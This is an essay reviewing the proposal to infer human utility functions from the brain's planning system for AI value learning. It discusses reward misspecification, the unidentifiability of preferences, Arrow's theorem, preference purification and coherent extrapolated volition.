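Marklund and colleagues construct an example in which a slight confusion does more than slight harm. An agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0, which it has only a small chance of leaving at each step. When it leaves, it enters an intermediate state with a reward of −1. From there it can reach a goal with a large reward, after which it returns to the common state.

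A hypothetical singer waits an average of 100 days for a booking, which brings one day of rehearsal, worth −1 to her, and one day of performance, worth 100. The whole cycle averages 102 days and yields 99, or about 0.97 a day. If a machine mistakenly gives rehearsal a reward of 5, a twentieth of the reward for performing, it calculates that the cycle yields 105, or about 1.03 a day, while endless rehearsal yields 5 a day. It therefore keeps her rehearsing forever, which gives her a true reward of −1 a day, the worst average possible in the example.

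Marklund and colleagues prove this in general for their three-state example. They consider a machine whose reward function mixes the person's true reward with her learned value. However small the share of learned value, the machine produces the worst possible outcome if the final reward is large enough and the wait long enough. They also prove that a common method of learning rewards from people's choices can recover learned value instead of reward, because it assumes that people don't look ahead when they choose.

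The theorem about slight mixing covers only this example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever large rewards come rarely and a useful but unpleasant state is easy to stay in, but they leave a general proof to future work. They also think their exact definition of mixing is probably too strict for real cases.

Reading learned values from a brain raises the same problem as inferring them from choices: it is hard to separate what a person values for itself from what they value for its expected results. When a monkey chooses between juices, it hardly matters whether a neuron encodes reward or expected reward, because the monkey is about to drink the juice. When a person considers money or a career, much of the signal would reflect what they expect the money or career to lead to.

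The planning system has an advantage here. In theory, it represents outcomes separately from their utilities, so researchers could try to read the utilities alone. But a planner that can't search the whole decision tree has to stop at some point and estimate the value of what lies beyond it, and that estimate again mixes means with ends. Value extrapolation could correct some of these errors. If Alice learned that vegetables did nothing for her health, she would presumably stop eating them. A machine could predict this only if its record of her values linked vegetables to health, rather than just assigning vegetables a single number.

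### Many values fit the same behaviour

Even researchers who know which quantity they want may be unable to identify it. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) treat behaviour as the result of an unknown reward function and an unknown planning algorithm, which covers everything that turns rewards into actions, including habits and biases. They show that any reward function fits any behaviour if it is paired with a suitable algorithm. This holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, so observing more behaviour doesn't help.

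An animal that presses a lever for spoiled cheese may dislike the cheese but press out of strong habit. It may want to press the lever and do so rationally. It may hate pressing and always do what it hates, or it may want nothing and simply press. All of these accounts predict the same behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity can't identify the right reward function among those that fit a person's behaviour equally well. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both a reward function and the algorithm that turns it into behaviour. Since any such pair is enough to work out the behaviour, no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Adding a few lines to a program that describes the behaviour is enough to specify that the person wants to do exactly that, so this account is about as simple as any could be. An account that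 people would find sensible has to specify which actions are mistakes, and they expect that to take a longer program.

Choosing the simplest explanation of behaviour can't even distinguish a person's values from their opposite. If every reward is reversed and the algorithm seeks the lowest reward instead of the highest, behaviour stays the same and the program grows very little. These arguments depend on a "reasonable" programming language, which nobody knows how to define exactly. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they go wrong, and that observation alone can't supply them.

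The 2012 proposal contains such an assumption, namely that the habit system's influence is error. But this doesn't settle the numbers. In the cheese example, the combined value was 3.2 and the habit system's stored value was 8. If w is the weight on planning, then

planning value = 8 − 4.8 / w

Different weights give very different answers:

| Weight on planning | Planning value of a press | Utility of the cheese |
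|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −4 | −5 |
| 0.5 | −1.6 | −2 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 4 |

The middle half of participants in the two-stage task had weights between 0.29 and 0.59. Over that range, the planning value in this example would run from about −8.6 to about −0.1. An observer who picked a typical weight would probably get the value's sign right but might get its size badly wrong. She could estimate the weight from a task like that one, but only by assuming in advance how each system computes its values and how the brain combines them.

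### What brain data can add

In a LessWrong post about the same result, Armstrong allows the observer to know even a person's "internal brain wiring", but uses this knowledge only to work out what the person would do. Muehlhauser could fairly object that the wiring contains more information than the behaviour does, since two brains can produce the same behaviour by different computations. If recordings showed a value of 8 in the putamen and −4 in the caudate, and the brain took a weighted average of them, the weight on planning would have to be 0.4, which would rule out the other rows of the table.

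*Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* (Zhu, 2026), an article by a student in a student journal, sets out this argument carefully, with smoking as its main example. Some economists hold that smokers follow a stable long-term plan in which cigarettes are worth their cost. Others hold that cues such as seeing a packet trigger smoking that the smokers themselves would call a mistake. According to Zhu, both accounts can predict the same uptake of smoking, the same response to expected price changes and the same stated wish to stop, but they imply different reward prediction errors, so brain recordings could in principle tell them apart. The existing recordings from adolescents don't, because they come from studies in which people looked at cues rather than made actual decisions to buy.

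Recordings also need calibration. Values can be negative but firing rates can't, so researchers would have to find which firing rate corresponds to zero value, perhaps using an outcome that the animal neither seeks nor avoids. To calculate the weight, they would also need the caudate and putamen signals in the same units. Zhu notes that if a signal is a straight-line function of value, researchers can use recordings to measure how much better one option is than another, but if it merely rises with value, they can only rank the options.

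Zhu argues that even if researchers solved all these problems, they couldn't learn from the data which quantity counts as the person's welfare. The British government's assessment of its Tobacco and Vapes Act 2026 used health as its standard and valued each year of healthy life at £70,000. Brain scans might have improved its account of why adolescents start smoking, but they couldn't have shown that health was the right standard.

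Armstrong's post has a simpler example. A program presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, after which the program presses a different button. Someone who reads the whole program still can't tell whether the outsider coerced it into abandoning what it wanted, freed it to do what it had wanted all along, or changed what it enjoys.

One reader thought Armstrong was overstating the problem. The reader had used a knife that morning to make a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, which seemed reason enough to reject the idea that he always did what he least wanted. Armstrong agreed that any one bad account is easy to reject, but thought so many would remain that ruling them all out would amount to specifying the right answer by hand. His later research tries to supply the missing assumptions.

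The reader has a point, since nobody would build a machine on the theory that people hate everything they do. Cases like smoking are harder, because sensible people disagree about which choices are mistakes. The 2012 assumption is easy to defend for the cheese because the stored value is plainly out of date, but a smoker may know every relevant fact and still want a cigarette.

### Combining different people's values

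In their footnote on combining different people's preferences, Muehlhauser and Helm have in mind a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* lists the conditions Arrow placed on any method of combining preferences. The method should handle any coherent preferences, respect unanimous ones, give nobody dictatorial power, and compare two options using only people's preferences between those two. Except in the simplest cases, no method meets all these conditions.

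Muehlhauser and Helm reply that the theorem is a severe problem only if preferences are ordinal, meaning that they rank options without specifying the distances between them. They believe the brain encodes preferences cardinally, with distances as well as order. Muehlhauser had already argued this under his username, lukeprog (2011), in *Cognitive Neuroscience, Arrow's Impossibility Theorem, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, where he proposed "action potentials per second" as the natural unit of preference.

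Wei Dai, a regular contributor to LessWrong, replied that modern economists already use cardinal preferences, namely von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities, and still don't know how to combine them. Multiplying all of one person's utilities by the same positive number changes none of her choices, so her choices don't determine the unit her utilities are measured in. Suppose Ann prefers a park to a library by 10 and Bob prefers the library by 6. Adding their utilities favours the park, but doubling Bob's numbers makes the library win, even though his preferences are the same. Ehud Kalai and David Schmeidler proved a version of Arrow's theorem for cardinal preferences in 1977, and their result came up in a later LessWrong discussion of the subject, *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013).

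Firing rates don't solve this. If Ann's neurons speed up by 10 spikes a second and Bob's by 6, she may care more, or she may just have faster neurons. A commenter called roystgnr imagined someone who alters his own brain to multiply all his values by 100. He would make the same choices as before but count for a hundred times as much. Muehlhauser told Wei Dai that he didn't know how to solve the problem and that his post was only about Arrow's theorem.

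The footnote is right that a machine needs a measure of how strongly people prefer things before it can add up their preferences. Brain data might provide this measure within one person. Comparing strengths across people also requires a moral decision, such as giving everyone the same range from worst outcome to best, and more accurate measurements of neurons wouldn't settle it.

### Current work with brain data

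In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) list inferring the brain's reward functions among the ways neuroscience might make AI safer. They would combine artificial neural networks trained on particular tasks, inverse reinforcement learning (working backwards from behaviour to rewards), and evolutionary comparisons between species, which could help separate innate reward from what people have learned to value. Armstrong and Mindermann's criticism of inverse reinforcement learning applies here, so it would need assumptions from elsewhere. Mineault and colleagues say that many of the proposals they list are still embryonic and often exist only in white papers, blog posts and short presentations.

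*A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Donoso, 2026) proposes training foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots, partly on brain recordings. Developers commonly train these models on people's ratings of their answers. Donoso argues that ratings capture only part of how people value things, and suggests supplementing them with neural signals, a method the paper calls "reinforcement learning from human brain". Because neural data are scarce and expensive, developers would use them only for the most valuable training steps. The proposal is theoretical. Donoso cites experiments in which neural data improved models for tasks such as image recognition and robotic movement, but describes the approach as largely unexplored for higher cognition.

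Donoso's method could be useful without extracting anyone's utility function, since a signal only has to improve on ratings alone. But a developer would still have to choose which signal to reward. Zhu warns that a system which maximised activity in the striatum might push people towards things that are rewarding now but bad for them later. The blogger Scott Alexander similarly worried that the neurons described in Muehlhauser's 2011 post encoded something close to wanting, while he thought CEV should start from something closer to approving.

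## Whether the planning system's preferences are consistent and deserve authority

Muehlhauser and Helm attribute inconsistent choices to the habit and Pavlovian systems. If the planning system also ranks the same options differently in different circumstances, removing the other two systems won't leave a utility function. Even if the planning system is consistent, someone still has to explain why its preferences, rather than those of the other systems, should count as the person's values.

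### Mugs, snacks and gambles

In 1990 Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler reported an experiment with coffee mugs. Some students chose between a mug and various sums of money. Others received a mug and said whether they would sell it for each of the same sums. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden point out in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016) that both groups faced the same problem, since everyone would leave with either a mug or some money. Yet the median value of the mug was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. The experimenters had assigned the students at random, so a difference in tastes is an unlikely explanation.

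It isn't clear what price a planner free of habits would have put on the mug. If it assigns utility to what the student takes home, it would set the same price in both groups, but the results don't show whether that price is $3.12, $7.12 or something else. If it assigns utility to gains and losses, and losing a mug counts about 2.3 times as much as gaining one, it would produce both prices even without habits.

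Habit doesn't obviously explain the high prices the sellers asked, since they had only just received their mugs and had no history of reward for keeping them. The experiment doesn't rule out a general habit of asking high prices, or a Pavlovian pull towards an object already in their hands. But the two groups differed in ownership, which is one of the shifting reference points that Muehlhauser and Helm mention without assigning them to any one system.

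Attention causes similar trouble. In another experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, workers picked a free snack to receive a week later. Even when the delivery time was the same, they were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack, such as a Mars bar, if they chose in the late afternoon, when most of them were probably hungrier. In the cheese example, the planning system did better than habit because it valued food according to the animal's present need. Here the same sensitivity may be the problem, because today's hunger doesn't affect how hungry someone will be next week.

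The economist Maurice Allais devised choices that are still harder to blame on habit. In a version by the statistician Leonard Savage, people consider two pairs of gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of $2,500,000 | Chance of $500,000 | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| 3 | 0 | 11% | 89% |
| 4 | 10% | 0 | 90% |

Many people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, winning $500,000 a utility of u, and winning $2,500,000 a utility of v, the first preference requires u > 0.1v + 0.89u, which simplifies to 0.11u > 0.1v. The second preference requires 0.1v > 0.11u, so no values of u and v satisfy both.

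People have no stored values for gambles like these, and a written question gives them nothing to approach or flee, though a sure thing may have some instinctive appeal. A planner that always maximized expected utility would never make this pair of choices. So either the planning system doesn't always maximize expected utility, or something overrides it even when people stop to think.

Savage first made the usual choices, which embarrassed him because they broke his own axioms. He then imagined the gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets. Within each pair of gambles, 89 tickets pay the same whichever gamble he takes, so he ignored them. In both pairs, this left a choice between $500,000 for certain and a 10 in 11 chance of $2,500,000. He preferred the certain sum, so he switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 and concluded that he had corrected an error.

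Savage used a third choice to resolve the conflict between his first two. A supporter of the 2012 proposal could see this as planning at its best, but Infante and colleagues see no reason to think that this line of reflection leads to the uniquely correct answer. Savage would have satisfied expected utility theory equally well by keeping Gamble 4 and giving up Gamble 1.

### The rational agent inside the shell

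Some economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct the preferences a person would have shown without them. Infante and colleagues call this preference purification. Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use it to justify "nudges", such as putting fruit at the front of a cafeteria counter. Infante and colleagues argue that these economists picture a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The economists use psychology to explain the shell but never explain how the agent inside reasons or why its preferences would be consistent.

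In their example, Joe takes whichever of cake and fruit is more prominent on the counter. They imagine a SuperReasoner with Joe's tastes, Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. The SuperReasoner knows exactly how fruit would affect his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But if those facts don't settle which is better overall, he can take whichever is more prominent, as Joe does, without making an error in reasoning. Removing every mistake from Joe's reasoning might therefore leave his choices inconsistent.

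The 2012 proposal is a kind of preference purification, but it names a real mechanism. Neuroscientists can describe how a planner computes values and have some idea where in the brain this happens. Infante and colleagues anticipate a similar reply, in which the inner agent is the slow, reflective half of the mind. They answer that this half evolved as an addition to older, automatic processes, so it may not be able to make decisions without them. They also argue that assuming its preferences are consistent is unjustified.

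The lesion studies partly answer the first point, since rats with damage to the habit circuit still pursue goals. The second point stands, because multiplying probabilities by utilities gives a consistent ranking only if the utilities stay fixed, and the mug and snack examples suggest that they may not. Muehlhauser left this question open, so the objection doesn't refute him, but it makes the outcome he hoped for less likely.

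Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying more for the same electricity because the tariffs are confusing. The spoiled cheese is another such case. The proposal is most convincing in these cases, although researchers can identify the mistake without a brain scanner.

### Purification without an inner agent

In *On the Econ within*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman (2016) replies to Infante and colleagues, who had criticised his earlier work. He disputes their charge that purified preferences have no psychological basis, arguing that we can sometimes work out what a person would prefer without supposing an inner agent. For example, if Joe generally cares about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his sugar binges, we can infer that he would really prefer the fruit.

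Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) answer in *‘On the Econ within’* by describing two moments in Joe's life. In front of the mirror, he notices his waistline and regrets the cake. In the cafeteria, he is hungry and thinks that life should have room for small pleasures and some spontaneity. He would also feel regret if he found he had brought too little money for cake. Asking Joe which moment shows his true self doesn't help, because his answer may also depend on when he is asked.

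A brain scan might well have the same problem. Joe weighs the consequences both times, so his planning system could favour fruit when he is looking in the mirror and cake when he is standing at the counter. Researchers would then have two accurate readings of the right system and no way to choose between them.

A later defence of purification drops the inner agent. It defines a person's purified preferences as the ones she would have if her attitudes were made coherent with as few changes as possible. The process that produced them doesn't matter. If Joe intends to stay healthy and believes that this means choosing fruit, coherence requires him to intend to choose fruit. But he could also become coherent by giving up his intention to stay healthy, which is just as small a change. To break such ties, the defence uses common knowledge about welfare, such as the fact that health is usually good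 for people.

Muehlhauser could welcome this defence because it allows for inconsistency within the planning system, but it also makes that system less important. Coherence would come from editing a person's attitudes, and the tie-breakers would come from outside her brain, as Zhu found for the choice of a welfare standard. Some ties would also be hard to break. Someone who values a mug at $7.12 when selling and $3.12 when choosing could become consistent by changing either figure, and common knowledge about welfare wouldn't settle which one to change.

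*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* concludes that there may be no general strategy for inferring true preferences from incoherent ones. Purification has to assume that a person's true preferences don't depend on context, which is hard to justify when her behaviour does.

### Love, friendship and the other two systems

Muehlhauser's post at first quoted Yudkowsky as saying that a consistent planning system would be as welcome as an enormous gift basket. Yudkowsky objected that he hadn't said so. Keeping only the part with a coherent utility function would make coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) much easier, and this convenience made him worry about losing love and friendship.

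One commenter argued that natural selection acted only on the combined output of the three systems, so it wouldn't necessarily have made any one of them trustworthy alone. Suppose a parent's planning system values comforting a crying baby at 5 and finishing some work at 7, while a Pavlovian pull towards the baby adds 4. The parent goes to the baby, because 9 is more than 7. Parents like this one already looked after their children, so there would have been no selection pressure to raise the planner's 5. A machine that served only the planner's values would favour the work.

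People also make plans for those they love, so the planning system must contain some of what Yudkowsky feared losing. Parents save for years to pay for their children's education, which neither reflex nor habit easily explains. No one knows how much of love would be missing. Another reader of the post described often thinking in a nearly sociopathic way and relying on empathy and ethical inhibitions to take even abstract moral problems personally. For someone like that, what lies outside the planning system might matter a great deal.

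A third commenter expected people to reject most of what all three systems produce. On this view, the fact that a brain computes a value is not a reason to act on it. The planning system would then have no special authority, and reflection alone would determine which values to act on.

### Which system does the endorsing

Muehlhauser could accept much of this, because he and Helm judge a system by whether we would endorse it on reflection. The planning system's sophistication is only their reason for expecting it to pass that test. Sophistication alone doesn't give a system moral authority, since a chess program looks further ahead than any person and we don't take moral advice from it.

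But reflection also happens in a brain. Someone who considers what kind of person to be imagines different futures and evaluates them, which is what the planning system does. If that system produces the endorsement, its approval of its own preferences is weak evidence that they deserve authority. If feelings from the other systems influence the verdict, those systems already help determine what the person values, and it's unclear why they should be excluded afterwards.

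The chapter's examples of desires about desires don't all favour planning. Mary wants cake and wishes she didn't, which fits the argument. But Ryan, who lost his sexual desire for his wife after a brain injury, wishes he had it back. Anthony, a sociopath, reads about altruism and wishes he wanted to help people. Both men have presumably reflected, and they want more of the kind of feeling that Muehlhauser might have discarded as Pavlovian.

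Some circularity is unavoidable, since people can only judge their values with the minds they have. Researchers could reduce it by asking a person to judge a desire in many moods and settings, and trusting the judgments that stay the same. A habit of pressing a lever for spoiled cheese would fail every time, Ryan's wish would probably pass, and Joe's cake would remain undecided. But this test assesses desires one at a time, and those that pass might not all come from one system.

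### Extrapolating from flawed values

Even a consistent planner can have bad values. Its beliefs may be false, and a person raised to despise her neighbours could plan their ruin without contradicting herself. This is why Muehlhauser and Helm also want value extrapolation. They draw on philosophical "ideal preference" or "full information" theories, which explain a person's good in terms of what she would want under better conditions.

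They claim that this approach would let a machine use what people would want after reflection rather than what they want today, which would leave room for moral progress. They also say extrapolation might resolve contradictions within a person's preferences, simplify them by removing accidents of evolution and culture, such as a craving for ice cream, and make different people's values converge. In the chapter's example, Johnny wants to worship Jesus and Abir wants to worship Allah, and their desires may move closer if both learn that neither exists. Neither man would accept that premise, so the extrapolated desires depend heavily on which beliefs the machine takes to be true.

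Muehlhauser and Helm want to start from a consistent system because they hope to extrapolate it to a unique set of final values. Even if extrapolation can resolve contradictions between values, the result could depend on which values the machine corrected first.

In 1994, the philosopher David Sobel raised four objections to full-information theories. In *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013) ask whether these objections also threaten the extrapolation of one person's values. They discuss theories on which something is good for a person if an ideal version of her would advise her to pursue it. The theories refer to advice because the ideal version has different needs from the ordinary person. Someone who knows everything wouldn't want to look up when a film starts, but she would still advise her ordinary self to.

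Sobel's first objection is that a person's ideal version changes over time, so she has many ideal advisers who may disagree. The next two concern experience. Perhaps nobody can judge certain lives without living them, and living one life can prevent a person from judging another fairly. The adviser would then have to live each life with no memory of the others and recover all the memories at the end. But remembering a life may be so unlike living it that she misjudges it, or the process may drive her mad. Finally, a perfected adviser might see the ordinary person much as we would see ourselves after severe brain damage, and decide that this person would be better off dead.

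Muehlhauser and Williamson suggest simulating many versions of the person, extrapolated from different times and along different paths, and letting them vote and bargain in a parliament, an idea adapted from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The parliament gives conflicting advisers a way to reach a decision and doesn't require amnesia. Muehlhauser and Williamson concede that the fourth objection may still apply, and that no member of the parliament will have lived enough lives to compare them all. They think CEV can tolerate some error because it is a method for finding out roughly what is good for someone, whereas the theories Sobel criticizes are meant to define it.

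A commenter on their post asked why a parliament should settle conflicts within one person when nobody accepts it as a final answer to conflicts between people. The question applies to Joe because his mirror self and his cafeteria self would both have seats, and the result would depend on how many each received.

In his reply to the post, Yudkowsky traced the fourth objection to people's tendency to judge outcomes relative to their present position and to weigh losses typically 2 to 2.5 times as much as gains. The gap between the two prices for the mug is in this range. Such judgments can produce circular preferences, so he thought any extrapolation would have to convert them into judgments about the outcomes themselves. An adviser who had made this conversion would no longer regard an ordinary life as a terrible loss. Yudkowsky also doubted that people must live a life to judge it correctly.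 If he became addicted to heroin, he would think taking it was a wonderful idea, and he didn't want an AI to count that in heroin's favour.

He didn't explain how to make the conversion. He also warned that extracting a coherent utility function from a messy model of a person is not as simple as "conducting a point surgery" and then extrapolating. The 2012 proposal comes close to that approach, since it would remove two systems and extrapolate the third.

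### Whether a utility function is the right target

Some critics would not look for a utility function at all. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) criticises the "preferentist" approach. This approach assumes that preferences represent human values adequately, that being rational means satisfying one's preferences as fully as possible, and that matching AI systems to preference data will make them safe. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want richer models of how people with limited powers of reasoning weigh their values and act on them.

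Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values to see how common these assumptions are. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, they report that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87% used some form of utility maximisation. Only 3% described values in the social setting that gives them meaning. The large shares for preferences and utility aren't surprising, because the team collected the papers by following citations to four influential works, most of them about training models on human feedback.

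Smart and colleagues argue that anyone who adopts this framework also adopts, usually without defending it, a theory that values belong to individuals, stay the same, and fit on a single scale. They prefer to take seriously the view that love, knowledge, piety and justice are each good in themselves, and that values vary between societies. They also doubt that each person's brain computes a single utility function.

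Muehlhauser proposed to find out whether that last claim was true, and he rejected the idea that behaviour reveals what people value. But he would still record values one brain at a time. If people work out what justice requires by arguing with one another, scanning each person beforehand would miss the result. Yudkowsky's extrapolation, however, does imagine people growing up further together.

The best defense of the proposal is that a utility function need not reduce everything to one good. It can give weight to love, knowledge and justice, as long as it ranks every combination of them. The examples of Joe and the mugs call that complete ranking into question, but Muehlhauser could settle for a partial one. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, whose method Infante and colleagues also discuss, would keep only the preferences that hold however the choice is framed, and leave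 other comparisons unranked. Judging by the two medians, a typical student prefers the mug to $3 and $8 to the mug, whether she is choosing or selling. Researchers could record both preferences and leave open how she ranks the mug against amounts in between.

A machine with such an incomplete ranking could ask the person, or avoid closing off either option. Gaps in the ranking needn't make the machine easy to exploit. A common argument for consistency is that someone with circular preferences can lose money through a series of trades that each look attractive. But Infante and colleagues point out that an agent that never trades can't lose money this way, even though no single ranking fits its behaviour.

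Developers who needed a complete utility function could fill the gaps themselves. Infante and colleagues do not object to this in economics, provided nobody claims to have discovered the missing preferences. They give the example of a doctor who must treat an unconscious patient whose earlier answers about risk contradict one another. The doctor may reasonably make the answers consistent so that a decision can be reached. Developers who did the same for an AI would have to defend their additions on moral grounds, because no measurement of the planning system would support them.
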